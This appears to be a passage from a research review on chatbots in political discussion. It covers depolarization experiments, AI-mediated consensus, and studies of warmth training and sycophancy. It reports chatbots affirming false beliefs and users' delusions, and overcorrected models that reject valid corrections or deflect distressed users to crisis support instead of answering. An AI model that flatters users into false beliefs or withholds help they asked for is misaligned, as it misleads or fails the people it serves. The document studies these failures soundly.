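A direct test would vary tone and content separately. It would randomly assign people to a courteous or blunt chatbot that disagrees with them, and the chatbot would give only half of each group facts against their view. No published experiment appears to have done this in a live conversation. Rathje and colleagues varied the facts together with which side the chatbot took. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues varied respect and evidence separately, but only in a single reply.

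The table uses invented numbers to show what each explanation predicts. Each figure is the average movement towards the other side, in points.

| Explanation | Courteous, with facts | Courteous, no facts | Blunt, with facts | Blunt, no facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only facts matter | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Courtesy persuades by itself | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Courtesy makes facts easier to accept | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

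The last two explanations make the same prediction for chatbots that give facts, so an experiment without the other two groups couldn't tell them apart. The key quantity is how much more facts achieve when the tone is courteous:

(courteous with facts − courteous without) − (blunt with facts − blunt without)

This is 2 points if courtesy makes facts easier to accept, and zero under either of the other explanations.

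Detecting such a difference between differences takes many people. With n people in each of the four groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5.6/√n standard deviations. Suppose that blunt facts have an effect of 0.27 standard deviations, about what Hruschka and Appel found for arguing, and that courtesy increases it by half. Detecting that increase would take about 1,700 people per group, or 6,900 in total. This is several times the size of the experiments by Rathje and colleagues or Hruschka and Appel, but less than a tenth the size of Hackenburg and colleagues'.

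The courteous and blunt chatbots would also need to present the same facts. Researchers could write the evidence first, have a model reword it in each tone, and ask independent readers to check that neither version dropped a claim or conceded a point. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* found that models can make a reply sound more receptive without changing its verdict.

A fifth group that chatted about something unrelated would show whether blunt disagreement without facts makes people hold their views more strongly. If participants could leave at any time and the results counted everyone who started, the experiment would also capture any benefit courtesy has by keeping people in the conversation long enough to hear the evidence.

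## When opinions stay the same, what else changes and does it last?

A conversation that doesn't change someone's opinion on immigration can still change how they feel about the other side, how far apart they think the two sides are, how they write to opponents, or whether they keep talking to them. Any of these changes could count as better discourse, but one often happens without the others, and warmer feelings towards opponents have mostly faded within weeks.

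### Allies who disagree and opponents who agree

In September 2025, Kim and colleagues asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue that mattered to them and write down their position. A language model summarised each position, and participants corrected the summary where necessary. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with the summary and how much they thought members of each party would.

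Each person next had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that posed as a member of one party. Among real people, party and opinion usually go together, so talking to someone from the other party usually also means encountering disagreement. Kim and colleagues separated the two by randomly assigning the chatbot's party and stance. The chatbot was civil in every version.

The table shows how three of the groups differed from people who talked to an ally who agreed with them. Figures with an asterisk were calculated from the published ones.

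| Outcome | Ally who disagreed | Opponent who agreed | Opponent who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −3.1 | −5.3 | −3.0 |
| Warmth towards own party (0–100) | −2.3 | −1.0 | −0.7* |
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +0.8* | +4.3 | +2.3 |
| Perceived gap between the parties on the issue (0–100) | −4.6 | −9.6 | −0.9* |
| Extremity of own position | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
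| Satisfaction with the chat (5-point scale) | −0.80 | −0.28 | −0.71 |
| Willingness to have more such discussions (5-point scale) | −0.23 | −0.63 | −0.82 |

Affective polarization averaged 47.5 points before the chats. An agreeing opponent reduced it by 11%, mostly because people warmed to the other party. A disagreeing ally reduced it by 7%, mostly because people cooled towards their own party, which few would call an improvement in public debate. The effect of the disagreeing opponent is less certain, because it disappeared among people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

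Nobody's position changed detectably. But participants were rating a summary of their own view that they had just approved, so most probably already agreed with it strongly and had little room to agree more. The result is therefore better evidence that a short chat with a dissenter didn't soften people's views than that agreement didn't harden them.

Satisfaction was a poor indicator of how well people argued. They wrote their most responsive and detailed replies to the opponent that disagreed with them, even though they were least willing to talk to that opponent again.

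### Why surprising agreement isn't flattery

The agreeing ally and the agreeing opponent both took the participant's side. Flattery is about the user, but agreement from an opponent is also evidence about the opponent's party.

Suppose Fay, a Democrat who opposes tariffs, thinks that either 20% or 60% of Republicans share her view, and considers the two equally likely. Her best guess is 40%. If she then meets a Republican who agrees with her, her best guess rises to 50%, because she is three times as likely to meet one if the true share is 60%. If she thinks that either 85% or 95% of Democrats share her view, again with equal odds, meeting a Democrat who agrees raises her best guess only from 90% to 90.3%. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people who had met an agreeing opponent placed the other party 11 points closer to their own position than people who had met an agreeing ally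 did.

But the chatbot would have agreed with Fay whatever she had written, so its agreement wasn't evidence about actual Republicans. If she treats it as a typical Republican, she mistakes a reply designed to match her view for independent evidence, which is the mistake sycophancy relies on. Her picture of Republicans becomes more accurate only if she started out too pessimistic. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people often exaggerate how extreme the other party is, but each participant wrote their own statement, so there was no poll to check their impressions against.

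Real figures would avoid the problem. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe research in which showing people accurate charts of what each side thinks increased agreement across parties.

### Two studies in which opinions did move

Kim and colleagues conclude that polarization can fall without persuasion, but it can also fall when people are persuaded. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 469 Americans argued with a chatbot about issues such as postal voting or oil drilling, while another 58 wrote an essay alone. Half of the chatbot group had to argue for their own view and half against it. The chatbot always argued against the side the participant was assigned.

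People who argued for their own view moved further towards the other side than devil's advocates, who argued against theirs (by 0.20 standard deviations). They also narrowed the gap between how they saw supporters and opponents by more (0.21). The researchers had expected devil's advocates to soften more, as students do in classroom debates. The people arguing for their own view probably softened more because they spent about 15 minutes hearing counterarguments, while the devil's advocates heard an articulate chatbot defend what they already believed. The change of opinion statistically accounted for only 15% of the extra narrowing in how they saw the two sides, so most of it didn't depend on persuasion.

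Although some outcomes improved, arguing for their own view with the chatbot lowered people's support for democratic norms by 0.35 standard deviations compared with writing an essay. Many people had started at the top of that scale, so a fall was easier to detect than a rise.

In Zhu and colleagues' study, whether the chatbot was combative or cooperative made little difference to people defending their own view. Both versions ended by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments, which may have softened the combative one. In Hruschka and Appel's study, by contrast, an accepting chatbot left people warmer towards opponents than a firm one did.

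Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found nearly the reverse of Kim and colleagues' pattern, with opinions changing and feelings mostly staying the same. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans talked to a chatbot about aid to Ukraine for up to six minutes. One version tried to persuade them towards the middle of a 7-point scale. The other was meant to make them "feel validated in their opinions" and leave more confident.

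People who talked with the persuading chatbot ended up 0.39 points closer to the middle than those who talked with the validating one (95% interval 0.26 to 0.52). They also said they understood their opponents better, but they felt no warmer towards them and were no more likely to think they shared the same moral values. They enjoyed the chat less and trusted the chatbot less. The gap between liberals and conservatives did not visibly widen after the validating chat, in which the chatbot told people on both sides that they had a point.

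The second experiment compared a chatbot with a human persuader and a written list of the same arguments, this time on immigration. People moved towards the middle after the chatbot and the text. They moved less after the human, and that change was not statistically significant. It's hard to say how much of this was persuasion, because there was no untreated group and Walter had excluded everyone who started at the midpoint. Random changes in people's answers would also have brought the average closer to the midpoint.

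The chatbot made people slightly more likely to say that opponents shared their moral values, by 2.9 points out of 100, while the human and the text both lowered understanding of opponents. But the groups behaved similarly when participants could share a $1 bonus with someone who disagreed with them. Participants in each group gave away an average of 20 to 25 cents.

### Whom people choose to talk to

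Outside experiments, people can leave a conversation they don't like. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) tested whether AI-suggested messages affect where people go. In total, 711 Americans took part in 80 online sessions of four rounds each. In each round, groups of three or four discussed a divisive topic for three minutes, and then anyone could stay, join another group or start a new one.

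In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages that people could send, edit or ignore. One version received only the writer's position and instructions to reinforce it, even if it was divisive. A second version also received the other group members' positions, with instructions to acknowledge their points and look for common ground while staying consistent with the writer's view.

Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point, but with the second kind of suggestion, groups became more mixed in opinion. Huq and colleagues measured this with the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, which is 1 if people talk only to those who agree with them and about 0 if they mix at random. It fell by 0.135 over the session, but did not fall comparably with the self-centred suggestions or with no help. People switched groups about equally often in every condition, so the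 suggestions affected which groups they moved to.

The self-centred suggestions increased the number of messages by up to 38%, and the average opinions of different groups moved further apart than they did without help. An assistant that only helps people argue their own side more forcefully may therefore widen their disagreements.

Without help, people wrote less positively as the opinions around them became more varied. The suggestions that took others into account largely prevented this, which may be why mixed groups lasted. An on-screen reminder to acknowledge others' points worked less well, making messages slightly more positive but leaving groups no more mixed. Huq and colleagues ran the reminder sessions about nine months after the others, so that comparison isn't randomised.

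### Humbler comments from the same people

Suggestions can also change what people write without changing how they see themselves. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues studied 355 Americans who commented on abortion, climate change or immigration in a mock social network, where AI characters replied to them. For about half the participants, GPT-4.1 checked each comment before it appeared. If the comment didn't show intellectual humility, the writer received advice and a suggested rewording, but could still post the original.

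D'Alonzo and colleagues scored each comment as arrogant (−1), neutral (0) or humble (1). The advice raised the average by about 0.25, as if one neutral comment in four had become humble. People's ratings of their own humility didn't change, and they posted just as often. The researchers asked people for their views on the issues only beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether opinions changed.

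The gain in humility may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. GPT-4.1 suggested how to make the comments humbler and then scored them, so anyone who posted its rewording was scored by the same model that wrote it. In a comparison with human labels, GPT-4.1 classed as neutral about 40% of the comments that people had labelled humble.

### What was left after a few weeks

Three of these studies contacted people again.

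| Study | Time before follow-up | Share who returned | What had faded | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | At least four weeks | 82% | Changes in warmth towards either party, and the smaller perceived gap between them | People who had met a disagreeing ally still saw themselves as 3.9 points further from their own party |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two weeks | 66% | Better opinions of the other side, and lower political intolerance | Devil's advocates had become slightly more inclined to take other people's perspective |
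| Walter, Ukraine experiment | About 29 days | 70% | – | Opinions still closer to the middle |

Two studies improved participants' feelings towards their opponents and later checked whether the improvement had lasted, and in neither case had it. The drop in divisiveness that Argyle and colleagues found had also disappeared within three months. The only lasting effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment was that participants felt more distant from their own side, which is not what most people running such projects hope to achieve.

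Some of the fading may have other explanations. Zhu and colleagues' second session began with a new topic, so people may have kept their better opinion of opponents on the first topic. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the immediate change may have come from people answering differently just after a pleasant chat, in which case there was less real change to fade.

Walter disguised the follow-up as an unrelated survey, with a different researcher's name and a new design, to keep people from giving the answers they thought the researcher wanted. This makes the lasting shift in opinion fairly convincing, although the evidence comes from one issue and one comparison with a validating chatbot. The evidence that devil's advocates' perspective-taking grew is much weaker, because it came from an unplanned analysis and the comparison group of essay writers had shrunk to ten people.

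All of these effects followed one or two conversations. News and friends reinforce people's feelings about a party every day, so a single chat may do little to change them. None of these studies tested whether weekly conversations would have a larger effect.

### Why positions converged under a mediator

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, got groups of people to converge on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. The members never spoke to one another. Instead, a system that the researchers named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, worked between them:

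1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system put forward the drafts that did best in this simulated election.
3. Members ranked these statements and wrote private criticisms of the winner.
4. The system revised the statement in response, and members ranked the new versions.

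The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of people on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. Mediation raised the score by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first of three samples, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

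Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions didn't converge. So the mediator contributed something beyond exposure to other views, although Tessler and colleagues recruited that comparison group separately.

The assistant in the gun-policy chats changed how each message sounded, but the two people kept their original positions. The Habermas Machine gave everyone a new statement to accept or criticise. Group members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time, and those who endorsed the final statement more strongly were more influenced by the other members' original views. Views converged similarly when the group preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, which suggests that the procedure mattered more than the AI.

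Part of the contrast also comes from how the studies measured opinions. Tessler and colleagues scored which side people were on, while the gun-policy study used a measure that could have missed a small convergence.

The evidence is mixed on whether such a system just wears down the minority. Majorities grew in 29–32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, while minorities grew in 20–26%. But the revised statements gave minority opinions 36% of the weight, although the minority averaged 29% of the group. Opinions also didn't change on every issue. In a representative sample of 200 people, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit stayed the same. Participants gave these positions soon after the discussions, so the results don't show how long the agreement lasted.

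According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, keeping people apart during AI mediation makes them more candid but gives up the trust, empathy and reciprocity that can grow when they meet. That loss may be acceptable for a committee that needs a text its members can sign, but it's more serious for neighbours trying to end a feud. Even an agreed policy can fail if the people who have to carry it out don't trust one another.

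### Is respect worth having if nobody moves?

Enríquez and colleagues draw on the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson to make mutual respect one of four principles for using AI in democratic debate. The best argument for valuing respect in itself is that every vote has losers, and a society needs them to accept the result. Discussion won't produce unanimity on abortion or guns, but people are more willing to accept a decision they opposed if they think the process was fair.

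One objection is that courtesy burdens some people more than others. D'Alonzo and colleagues cite the theorist Ian Ward's argument that civility can require people to tone down justified anger, and so to conform to unjust arrangements. Someone whose family faces deportation has more at stake in a discussion of immigration than their own open-mindedness. The humility advice shows how a tool can overlook this. The tool flagged neutral comments as well as arrogant ones, and 170 of the 175 people who could receive the advice got it at least once, whatever they had at stake. Huq and colleagues add that keeping people in mixed groups isn't a benefit if it exposes them to harassment or to others who hold power over them.

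Defenders can reply that people can respect someone and still be furious about a policy. D'Alonzo and colleagues similarly think humility leaves room for negative feelings and a serious tone. This is a good defence of a tool that can distinguish an insult from an angry argument, but a weaker defence of one that sends nearly everybody's comments back for improvement.

The other objection is that talk has little point if it never changes anyone's mind. If citizens would vote the same way after hearing each other out, they could skip the discussion and get the same result. Someone who listens politely but could never be persuaded is only waiting to speak. Enríquez and colleagues themselves say that deliberation gets its democratic value from changing people's preferences.

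But changing people's opinions isn't valuable in itself either. Walter's chatbot moved people towards keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level because that was the middle of the scale, and someone with good reasons for wanting more or less aid didn't obviously benefit. Walter concedes that most people favour depolarization until somebody names the position everyone should move to. Talking can also be useful before it changes anyone's mind. Huq and colleagues' participants rarely changed theirs, but those who stayed in mixed groups had more chances to hear a good objection.

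Enríquez and colleagues want deliberation to change minds, but they want citizens to do the persuading, not an AI, so they praise Argyle and colleagues' assistant for leaving opinions alone. They are comfortable with software that finds agreement people have already expressed, and warier of software that writes the consensus itself. The Habermas Machine falls between the two, since it wrote the statements but the members could criticise and reject them.

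If courtesy matters because it helps people accept losing a vote, its effects have to last until the vote. However, none of these experiments found warmer feelings towards opponents that lasted even a month, and none tested whether people became more willing to accept a decision that went against them.

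## Can a chatbot stay courteous without agreeing?

A chatbot can disagree courteously, as Hruschka and Appel's accepting chatbot did throughout its arguments. It is less clear whether developers can make a chatbot do this reliably. In one large set of experiments, models trained to sound warmer made more factual errors and agreed more often with false beliefs, although researchers in a later study dispute that warmth was the cause. Instructions and training can reduce sycophancy, but they can also make a chatbot resist users who are right.

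### Training models to be warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) used 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection. The researchers told GPT-4o to make the chatbot's replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions with verifiable answers.

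| Questions | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, and warmth training added 7.4 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worst-affected models and messages. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe this as "up to 30% less accurate", but a change in percentage points is different from a percentage change. A model that drops from 80% to 50% correct loses 30 points, which is 37.5% of its original accuracy.

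The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might answer that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

The reliability gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad, but did not widen significantly when they were angry or happy. So a warm chatbot may be least reliable for some of the people who most want comfort.

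To measure sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues added a wrong answer to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Warm models then had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models, and the researchers describe them as about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. But the warm models' error rate was also about 7 points higher when nobody suggested an answer, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect extra deference to the user.

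Warmth training left the models' general abilities mostly intact. Except for the smallest, they did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often.

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warm style, not the extra training, made the warm models less accurate.

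"Warm" meant much more than polite, however. The rewriting instructions in an earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), also called for reassurance, validation of feelings and the manner of a trusted friend. The experiments show that this combination can make models less reliable, but they didn't test ordinary courtesy.

### Was warmth the cause?

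Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) that Ibrahim and colleagues left out an important comparison with a model trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained each of three models of about 8 billion parameters twice, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models, calculated from the published scores, on three of the question sets that both studies used.

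| Questions | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | −7 points | −6 points |
| General knowledge | −7 points | −7 points |
| Medical knowledge | −5 points | −5 points |

Accuracy fell by about the same amount with or without the warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to how much the long, casual conversations used in training differ from factual test questions.

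This is a serious objection, but it doesn't explain why the cold models kept their accuracy after training on the same kind of conversations. Model size may be part of the reason, since Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions only of their larger models, while Shi and colleagues tested only small ones, which may lose skills more easily. Test format may also matter. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for falsehoods and medicine, where a friendly tone can do little to soften an answer, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues collected free-text replies. Training large models on warm, cold and unchanged replies, then scoring their free-text answers, would help settle the dispute.

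Shi and colleagues' own results also include some evidence against uniform warmth. In another experiment, they trained the models on 4,803 examples resembling the test questions. One version used a warm tone throughout. The other was direct for mathematics and law, firm for questions that invited sycophancy, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

Factual accuracy mostly stayed the same in both versions. But on a test of whether models stick to their beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth lowered scores in all three models, by 9 to 23 points. With the varied tone, scores fell by 6 to 8 points in two models and rose by 20 points in the third. So a chatbot may be able to sound warm and stay accurate, yet become less likely to state the facts under pressure.

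Varying the tone did little to reduce sycophancy. On a test that forced a choice between a sycophantic answer and another, the original models chose the other answer 4–6% of the time, and the retrained models 6–10%. The original models were already so sycophantic that they had almost no room to get worse, so the test can't show whether warmth increases sycophancy.

### Telling a chatbot not to agree

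The easiest remedy is to tell the chatbot not to simply agree. In a Georgia Tech simulation publicised in October 2026, this instruction reduced replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8%, but without the starting rate we can't tell how many such replies remained.

In other tests, similar instructions did too little or too much. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge disputes in which the user was one of the parties. Telling the models not to be sycophantic had little effect on a small Qwen model, which still sided overwhelmingly with the user, but it made GPT-4.1 biased against the user. Someone who adds "don't just agree with me" could therefore get an unfairly harsh verdict and mistake it for an honest one.

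A specific instruction may reduce sycophancy more than a plain instruction to avoid it. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had six models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero without making the models less responsive to real evidence. Simply telling models to avoid sycophancy reduced it only moderately and sometimes backfired.

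The effect of an instruction can also be temporary. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, simulated users with delusional beliefs and told the chatbot partway through to "be honest". The models objected to the user's claims, but went back to affirming them within a few turns. They could criticise the same claims correctly outside the conversation, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the change. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier agreement leads it to agree again, but hasn't tested this. Most of the trials used one model and small samples.

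### Asking instead of stating

Users can also reduce sycophancy by asking questions instead of making statements. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared questions with statements with similar content. It found that models were substantially more sycophantic towards statements, especially when the user sounded certain or wrote in the first person. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* reports that the tests covered 440 variations of wording and models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rephrasing statements as questions reduced agreement bias by 24%.

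A chatbot can turn a user's statement into a question before answering, so users don't have to remember to do it themselves. For example, "I'm sure my brother is being selfish about the house" could become "Is my brother being selfish about the house?" Dubois and colleagues found that this reduced sycophancy more reliably than an instruction not to be sycophantic.

The method is limited in personal disputes because a question can leave out the user's verdict but still relies on the facts they chose to include. If the user doesn't mention that the brother paid for the roof, the chatbot can't take that into account.

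### When chatbots resist people who are right

Developers can also train a model to keep its answer when a user objects. If they overcorrect, the chatbot may contradict people who are right or withhold support from people who need it.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether four small models keep correct answers when a user pushes back and change wrong ones when given evidence, as a good model should. When a model's answer was correct, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" When its answer was wrong, the model received a reference note with evidence for the right one.

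Training against pressure made three of the four models give way less on all four sets of questions. But on three of those sets, each model also became worse at accepting evidence when it was presented in at least one of two ways. The largest decline was for Llama-3.1 on a fact-checking task, where justified changes of answer fell by 48.9 to 53.7 points, while giving way fell by 32.9 points.

That trade can leave users worse off. Suppose users challenge the model 100 times on the fact-checking task, 50 times when it is right and 50 times when it is wrong and they give it good evidence. The figures below combine Llama-3.1's starting rates with the changes after training, using the larger fall in updating. They are approximate because the two sets of rates come from different samples of questions.

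| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a correct answer | 4 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Corrects a wrong answer | 40 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| Ends up correct | 44 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

The trained model is less sycophantic but ends up wrong more often. At these rates, the training improves accuracy only if more than about 62% of challenges are to correct answers.

The trade-off can be avoided in some cases. On questions about little-known people and works, the same model gave way 41.9 points less and accepted evidence about 10 points more often. Training on both goals together also helped, but it didn't improve both in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

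Even before this training, the models were less likely to accept a reference note when the user presented it as their own view. Updating fell by 7 to 15 points on average, although the evidence was identical. A model that defers too much when a user merely objects can therefore also give too little weight to that user's evidence.

Ma and colleagues also examined the models' internals to see why giving way is hard to separate from justified updating. The two behaviours relied on many of the same components, so training that suppresses one can weaken the other.

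*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes training designed to avoid this problem. When users tentatively offered a correct answer, the trained models accepted it 65–80% of the time, depending on the model. That was better than most other methods, but the models still rejected at least one in five valid corrections.

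All of these tests use questions with known answers. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most training methods depend on such answers too. Whether a user should forgive a sister has no known answer, so success on factual questions may not carry over to personal advice.

### Validating a feeling without endorsing a belief

A chatbot can overcorrect without contradicting anyone, by becoming cold or changing the subject when someone is upset. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, an unmodified Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. It sometimes referred people to crisis support instead of answering their question.

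Noshin and colleagues argue against removing sycophancy entirely, because some people in distress rely on affirming replies. Li and colleagues also want developers to keep supportive behaviour, but to intervene when repeated requests for validation start to reinforce a weak premise.

Therapists already separate support from agreement. Someone who believes their neighbours are spying on them may be wrong, but the fear is real. A therapist can acknowledge how exhausting it must be to feel watched at home without accepting that anyone is watching. This avoids reinforcing the belief and may make the person more willing to discuss other explanations.

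Separating courtesy from agreement matters most when a belief is delusional. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared simulated conversations about delusions with matched conversations about distress alone. Among open-source models, 73–81% of validating replies were unsafe in the delusional conversations, compared with 28–38% in the distress-only conversations.

Accepting the user's premise was the main difference. In delusional conversations, models that had accepted the premise for at least four turns in a row scored 0.24 for intervening to keep the user safe, compared with 0.60 in conversations about distress alone. These are correlations, but they fit the therapeutic advice. It is mostly harmless to go along with "I can't cope since the divorce", but accepting "my ex-husband controls my thoughts" makes the belief harder to challenge later.

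Commercial chatbots differ in how well they stay courteous without agreeing. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, whereas Claude and a newer ChatGPT model slowed the conversation down.

Gentle disagreement may not be enough for some users. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) notes that the chatbot often becomes part of the delusion, for instance when a user falls in love with it or believes it is sentient. A warm reply could then strengthen the user's attachment even while it questions the belief. Rehani and colleagues are concerned that the qualities that make a chatbot seem understanding may also make it sycophantic, in which case more empathy alone won't help.

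### A reply to someone angry with a friend

Suppose a user writes, "Hana cancelled on my birthday dinner an hour before it started. She said her boss made her stay late, but she just doesn't care about me. I'm right to end this friendship, aren't I?"

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | "You're absolutely right. A real friend would have been there, and you deserve people who put you first." |
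| Blunt | "No. She had to work. Ending a friendship over one dinner is childish." |
| Courteous without agreeing | "It makes sense that you're hurt and angry, with so little warning on your birthday. Hana says her boss kept her late, and if so, she may have had little choice and feel bad about it too. I've only heard about this from you, so I can't tell you who was right. Has she let you down like this before?" |

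The sycophantic reply states a guess about Hana's feelings as fact. The blunt reply also gives a verdict after hearing from only one person, and it insults the user, though it may look more honest. Naveed and Fain's objective persona was never this rude, but users still found it less respectful than the default chatbot.

The courteous reply accepts the user's anger but not the user's explanation for it. It describes Hana's side using only what the user wrote, without inventing an excuse for her. Including her side matters because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The reply ends with a question whose answer could change the advice, since repeated cancellations would be more serious than one.

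If Hana described the same evening to the chatbot, it should acknowledge how stressful her day was, explain why her friend was hurt, and again decline to give a verdict. If it tells each of them that the other was at fault, it is being sycophantic, even if its courtesy makes that hard to notice.

Declining to judge is not always right. If Hana had emptied the user's bank account, "I can't tell you who was right" would be evasive. If the user planned to publish Hana's private messages in revenge, the chatbot should advise against it, even if the user's anger is understandable.

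If the user pushes back only by repeating that Hana doesn't care, the chatbot has no reason to change its answer. But if they add that Hana posted photos from a party that evening, her excuse looks false, and a chatbot that kept defending it would be overcorrecting.
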